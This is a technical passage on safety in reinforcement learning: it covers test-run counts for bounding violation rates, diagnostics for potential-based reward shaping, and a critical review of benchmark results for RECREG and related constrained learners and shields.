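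Estimating the violation rate takes far more runs than bounding it when no violations have been observed. Goodall and Belardinelli use Hoeffding's inequality, by which log(2/δ)/(2e²) runs are enough to keep the error within e with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, that is 18,445 runs.

The designer must fix the number of episodes in advance, because someone who keeps testing until 299 clean episodes occur in a row will eventually pass any policy that sometimes behaves safely. Testing many policies and keeping one that passes causes a similar problem. If 20 policies each have a violation rate of exactly 1%, the chance that at least one completes 299 episodes without a violation is about 64%.

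The bound also applies only under the test conditions. A hundred-step episode provides little evidence about the thousandth step, and the robot may face few of the situations that matter. If an alarm rings once in every ten episodes, 299 episodes contain about 30 alarms. Even if the robot stops in time for all of them, the test shows only that it misses fewer than about one deadline in ten.

### Retraining with a different reward

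If the policy fails, retraining without the shaping helps locate the fault. If the unshaped learner is just as unsafe, the base objective is probably the problem. If one learner is safer than the other, it may be that at least one hasn't converged, that the shaping breaks a condition of the invariance theorem, or that the two policies have the same return but different violation rates.

Bahrpeyma warns that comparisons of short training runs can depend on the random seed, so each version needs several runs. Bahrpeyma also cites 2023 work by Gupta and colleagues, which found that potential-based shaping substantially impaired performance in some settings. Worse performance with shaping therefore doesn't show that the optimal policy has changed.

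The designer should also retrain with several penalties, each perhaps ten times the last. For the version of the two-route robot that can stay at the start and has a 0.1% risk on its long route, a perfect learner would produce these results:

| Penalty for a fall | Best policy | Falls | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short route | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | Long route | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 100 | Long route | 0.1% | 99.9% |
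| 1,000 | Stay at the start | 0% | 0% |

The stable middle range is reassuring because the designer doesn't have to set the penalty precisely. If falls are still declining at the largest penalty, the designer should try larger ones. If no penalty produces a policy that is acceptably safe and still completes the task, the designer may need a constraint or a different task reward.

### Profitable cycles and badly handled endings

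Bahrpeyma lists profitable cycles and unintended incentives at the end of an episode among the faults to look for in machine-generated rewards, but hand-written rewards can have them too. For potential-based shaping, adding up the discounted shaping rewards in every completed episode reveals both faults. The total should be −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting potential, whatever the agent did.

For the robot that earns a bonus of 0.5 for each alarm it clears, the shaping total is 0.45 in an episode with one alarm and 0 in an episode with none. This difference shows that the robot has an incentive to raise alarms. The same check detects a fall that ends the episode with the potential left at −10, because the total is then −9 instead of 0.

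Logged episodes can miss a loop that the agent hasn't yet discovered. In a finite model, the designer can set the base reward to zero and compute the highest and lowest shaping returns that any policy can achieve. For valid shaping, the two returns are equal. For the alarm bonus, they are about 2.37 and 0, which exposes the endless loop. In a larger environment, training an agent on the shaping reward alone may expose the same loop.

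### How nine learners performed

Goodall and Belardinelli provide one of the broader comparisons of safety and return. They tested learners on small simulated environments with these rules:

| Task | Environment and reward | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 20 buffer levels, 40 steps; −1 for each fast refill | *G ¬empty* |
| Bridge crossing, versions 1 and 2 | Slippery 20 × 20 grids, 400 steps; 1 for reaching the goal | *G ¬lava* |
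| Colour bomb, rules 1 and 2 | Slippery 9 × 9 grid, 100 steps; 1 for reaching a coloured goal | Rule 1: *G ¬B*. Rule 2: after reaching *B*, stay for one more step |
| Colour bomb V2, rules 1 to 3 | Slippery 15 × 15 grid, 250 steps; 1 for each coloured goal | Rules 1 and 2 as above. Rule 3: after *B*, reach *M* and stay for two steps, all within ten steps |
| Mini Pacman | 8,124 states, 100 steps; 1 for collecting food | *G ¬ghost* |

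The fixed-penalty learner, QL-λ, is Q-learning with a penalty coefficient of 100 on media streaming and 10 elsewhere. The researchers' own method, RECREG, trains one policy for the task and a backup policy for safety. It replaces a task action with a backup action when the estimated risk is too high. Its model-based version estimates the transition probabilities, while its model-free version estimates the risk directly. Each cell below gives the safety probability, followed by the mean return:

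| Task | Required safety | Fixed penalty | RECREG, model-free | RECREG, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.975; −22.29 | 0.961; −21.73 | 0.985; −22.88 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 0.998; 0.998 | 0.998; 0.998 | 0.998; 0.997 |
| Bridge crossing V2 | 0.99 | 0.985; 0.414 | 0.995; 0.665 | 0.985; 0.681 |
| Colour bomb, rule 1 | 0.95 | 0.998; 1.000 | 0.996; 0.911 | 0.980; 0.706 |
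| Colour bomb, rule 2 | 0.95 | 0.996; 0.996 | 0.996; 0.935 | 0.993; 0.885 |
| Colour bomb V2, rule 1 | 0.99 | 0.877; 20.48 | 0.980; 21.36 | 0.986; 18.52 |
| Colour bomb V2, rule 2 | 0.99 | 0.949; 22.66 | 0.978; 21.95 | 0.967; 24.90 |
| Colour bomb V2, rule 3 | 0.99 | 0.947; 22.39 | 0.979; 26.47 | 0.996; 23.22 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.883; 0.925 | 0.894; 0.912 | 0.984; 0.063 |

The fixed penalty worked on four of the nine tasks and missed the required safety level on the other five. Each version of RECREG missed that level on four tasks. The model-based version came close to it on Mini Pacman but almost never collected the food.

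The paper says that both versions consistently achieve the desired safety, with deviations mainly in larger state spaces. That claim is generous by the thresholds in its table headings. But its appendix gives Colour bomb V2 a threshold of 0.975, not 0.99. This matches the violation limit of 0.025 set there for the constrained learners. With 0.975, the model-free version passes all three Colour bomb V2 rules and misses the threshold only on Mini Pacman. The model-based version still misses on Colour bomb V2 rule 2, Bridge crossing V2 and Mini Pacman, and the fixed-penalty learner misses on all five.

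The other learners show how little one number reveals. Plain Q-learning has no safety penalty. SEM suppresses actions that it estimates to be risky, LCRL derives a reward from the formula, and PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag use a Lagrange multiplier. Their safety probabilities were:

| Task | Plain Q-learning | SEM | LCRL | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.438 | 0.990 | 0.986 |
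| Bridge crossing | 0.368 | 0.927 | 0.368 | 0.959 | 0.939 |
| Bridge crossing V2 | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.986 | 0.979 | 0.994 |
| Colour bomb, rule 1 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Colour bomb, rule 2 | 0.076 | 0.198 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.961 |
| Colour bomb V2, rule 1 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.538 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| Colour bomb V2, rule 2 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.412 | 0.942 | 0.853 |
| Colour bomb V2, rule 3 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.504 | 0.968 | 0.979 |
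| Mini Pacman | 0.396 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.891 | 0.894 |

SEM was perfectly safe on media streaming, but its return was −40, the worst possible. An episode lasts 40 steps and each fast refill gives a reward of −1, so SEM must have chosen a fast refill every time. Plain Q-learning had almost the best possible return, −0.017, but let the buffer run empty in every episode. On Bridge crossing, PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and CPO, another constrained method, met or nearly met the safety requirement but had a return of 0, so they never reached the goal. CPO scored 0.957 for safety on media streaming and 0.973 on Mini Pacman. The results tables don't include Recovery RL, which the paper calls the method conceptually closest to RECREG.

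### What the failures show about the penalty

On Mini Pacman, the learner with a fixed penalty of 10 reached a safety probability of 0.883. The exact version of RECREG, which receives the true transition probabilities, reached 0.997 with a return of 0.995. Its safety probability and return were both higher, so without discounting, any positive penalty would favour its policy over the fixed-penalty learner's. The same is true for V2 rule 3, where the exact version scored 0.997 and 26.29. These results therefore don't show that a penalty of 10 makes an unsafe policy optimal, since incomplete learning or discounting could explain the gap.

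Exploration may also have contributed. The safety figures come from the last 100 training episodes of each run, averaged over ten runs. The listed exploration settings still allow some random actions at that stage, at a rate of 5% in one setting. RECREG can override a random step into danger, but a fixed penalty can't block one. Testing the frozen policies without exploration would separate the two effects. With 100 episodes per run, even a run with no violations would only bound its policy's violation rate at about 3%.

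The exact version of RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks than ProbShield, which also needs the true probabilities. On media streaming, RECREG's safety probability was 0.951, about one standard error below the required 0.96. ProbShield reached 0.990 there, but only 0.985 on V2 rule 3, where the table lists a requirement of 0.99.

### Tests with neural networks

For Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli built their method into DreamerV3, a learner that trains partly on imagined sequences from its own model of the game. One rule required the submarine to surface only with a diver, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. The other was the 30-step deadline for surfacing. They report returns and violation rates:

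| Learner | Return, first rule | Violations per 10,000, first rule | Return, deadline | Violations per 10,000, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no safety method | 2,440 | 5.30 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a learned multiplier | 706 | 9.83 | 580 | 1.86 |
| AMBS, an earlier shield | 2,350 | 4.20 | 2,480 | 2.00 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.43 | 2,700 | 2.52 |
| PPO-Lag | 506 | 25.6 | 79.6 | 16.8 |
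| CPO | 543 | 23.9 | 342 | 22.0 |

RECREG had the highest return under both rules, and AMBS had slightly fewer violations. If the violation rates are per step, 2.52 per 10,000 would mean about seven violations in a full 27,000-step episode. A policy with a low violation rate can therefore have a very low probability of satisfying an "always" formula.

On the Safety Gym tasks, RECREG and AMBS performed similarly. On the simplest task, RECREG cut the violation rate from 0.056 to 0.005, and the return fell from 22.2 to 17.3. For a harder task, the printed rule is *G ¬(hazard ∧ vase)*, which only forbids touching a hazard and a vase at the same moment. The intended rule was probably to never touch either, which would require "or" instead of "and".

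### What the shaping ablation shows

Goodall and Belardinelli also added shaping to the violation cost on Colour bomb V2, in two forms. Both give each automaton state a value and use it as the potential. The automaton-based form computes the values with value iteration, and they rise as a violation gets closer. The cycle-based form uses the number of steps on the shortest path back to the automaton's initial state, and sets the value to infinity in violated states.

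With automaton-based shaping, the fixed-penalty learner collapsed to a safe policy that earned no reward. Cycle-based shaping improved both its safety and its return. RECREG's model-free version became slightly unstable and ended up with a suboptimal policy under automaton-based shaping, but learned more steadily and reached the optimum under cycle-based shaping. The paper presents these results as curves and descriptions for one environment. It also leaves unclear which rule the test used, because the ablation lists rule 2 with a 22-state automaton, while the environment description lists rule 2 with four states and rule 3 with 22.

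These results don't establish that some potentials make an optimal policy safer, because the cycle-based values are unbounded and the theorem doesn't cover them. Entering a violated state would bring an infinite penalty, and the next move would add γ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The software must use some other number, which the paper doesn't give. If that number is large and the episode ends before later moves cancel the penalty, the shaping acts as an extra penalty for violations, which could improve safety by itself.

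The automaton-based values are finite, and for the fixed-penalty learner, with its ordinary discount, they appear to meet the theorem's conditions as long as the software handles the 250-step limit correctly. If so, the collapse suggests a failure of learning rather than a change in the optimal policy. One possible cause is that the initial automaton state has a positive value. With a value of 0.9, a penalty coefficient of 10 and γ = 0.99, a robot that does nothing receives 10 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.09 per step. Every policy eventually receives the same shaping total, but an agent that finds this reward early may stop exploring. The cycle-based value is 0 in the initial state, so a robot that does nothing there receives no such reward.

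RECREG's backup policy breaks a condition in both forms of the theorem. It uses eventual discounting, so its costs are not discounted before a violation, but the shaping term still contains γ. Each step spent in an automaton state with value v therefore lowers the total cost by (1 − γ)v. With automaton-based values, this favours staying close to a violation, and the total cost can fall without limit. If the code follows the paper's equations, the suboptimal result is not a counterexample to the theorem.

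### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

An agent learns from a penalty by committing violations during training. When those violations are unacceptable, the designer needs a shield, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is too dangerous. A shield enforces its rule even when breaking it would earn more reward, as Jiang and colleagues showed with a cleaning robot.

A classical shield allows only actions that keep the probability of a violation at zero, the same kind of set that Jiang and colleagues used for their potential. Building it requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. It would block the two-route robot's short route no matter how rarely the robot falls there. A probabilistic shield can allow small risks, but building it requires the transition probabilities.

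RECREG's three versions differ in how much the designer has to know:

| Version | Knowledge of the environment | When the safety guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | All transition probabilities | From the start of training |
| Model-based | A horizon within which danger becomes visible | After enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | The same horizon | In the limit of endless learning |

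Only the exact version is guaranteed to be safe throughout training. For the model-based version, the proof requires an accurate estimate of every transition. With the paper's error setting of 0.0005, a horizon of 9 steps and the 225 squares of Colour bomb V2, its formula requires more than 100 billion visits to each state-action pair and about 79 million simulated runs per safety check. The experiments used 8,124 runs per check. The evidence for this version's safety therefore comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

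The shield's horizon also matters. If the sloping dock's risk of a fall is 0.00001 per step, the risk over nine steps is about 0.00009. A shield that looks nine steps ahead and allows a risk of 0.0001 would therefore let the robot park there, even though a fall is certain in the long run.

Even with exact probabilities, the total risk can exceed the bound in the main safety theorem. The theorem assumes that the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε and that the per-step risk allowances sum to at most ε. These two risks can add, so the total isn't always at most ε, as the theorem states. For example, let ε be 0.04, split evenly over 40 steps as allowances of 0.001. Suppose the first step carries an unavoidable risk of 0.039, so the shield uses the backup policy. At each of the other 39 steps, the task policy chooses an action with a risk of 0.00099, which the shield allows. The total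 risk is about 0.075. The bound holds if the backup policy's risk from the start and all the allowances together total at most ε.

In the neural-network tests, the researchers set the allowance to 0.01 at every step. The allowances add up to 270 over 27,000 steps, so the theorem gives no guarantee for these tests. They acknowledge that choosing the allowance freely gives up the formal guarantee.

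A policy trained with a shield can also come to depend on it. In simulation, the safety module from Cai and Vasile, a form of shield, tolerated errors of 25% to 40% in the physical parameters of its model. Without further guidance, however, the module affected exploration and the learned policy. In a cart-and-pole task, the learner kept steering towards the edge of the safe set and relied on the module's corrections.

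They therefore gave the agent a negative reward proportional to each correction, and trained it on the action it had proposed rather than the one the shield executed. The corrections shrank during training. RECREG instead assigns a value of 0 to every refused action, which requires all task rewards to be at least 0. Media streaming does not meet this condition because its rewards are negative, so a refused action looks better than any permitted action with a negative reward.

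The final test should match the deployed system. If the shield will stay in place, the designer should test the policy with it on and record how often it intervenes. If the robot will run without the shield, the test has to be run without it too, since a lack of violations under the shield doesn't show what the policy would do alone.
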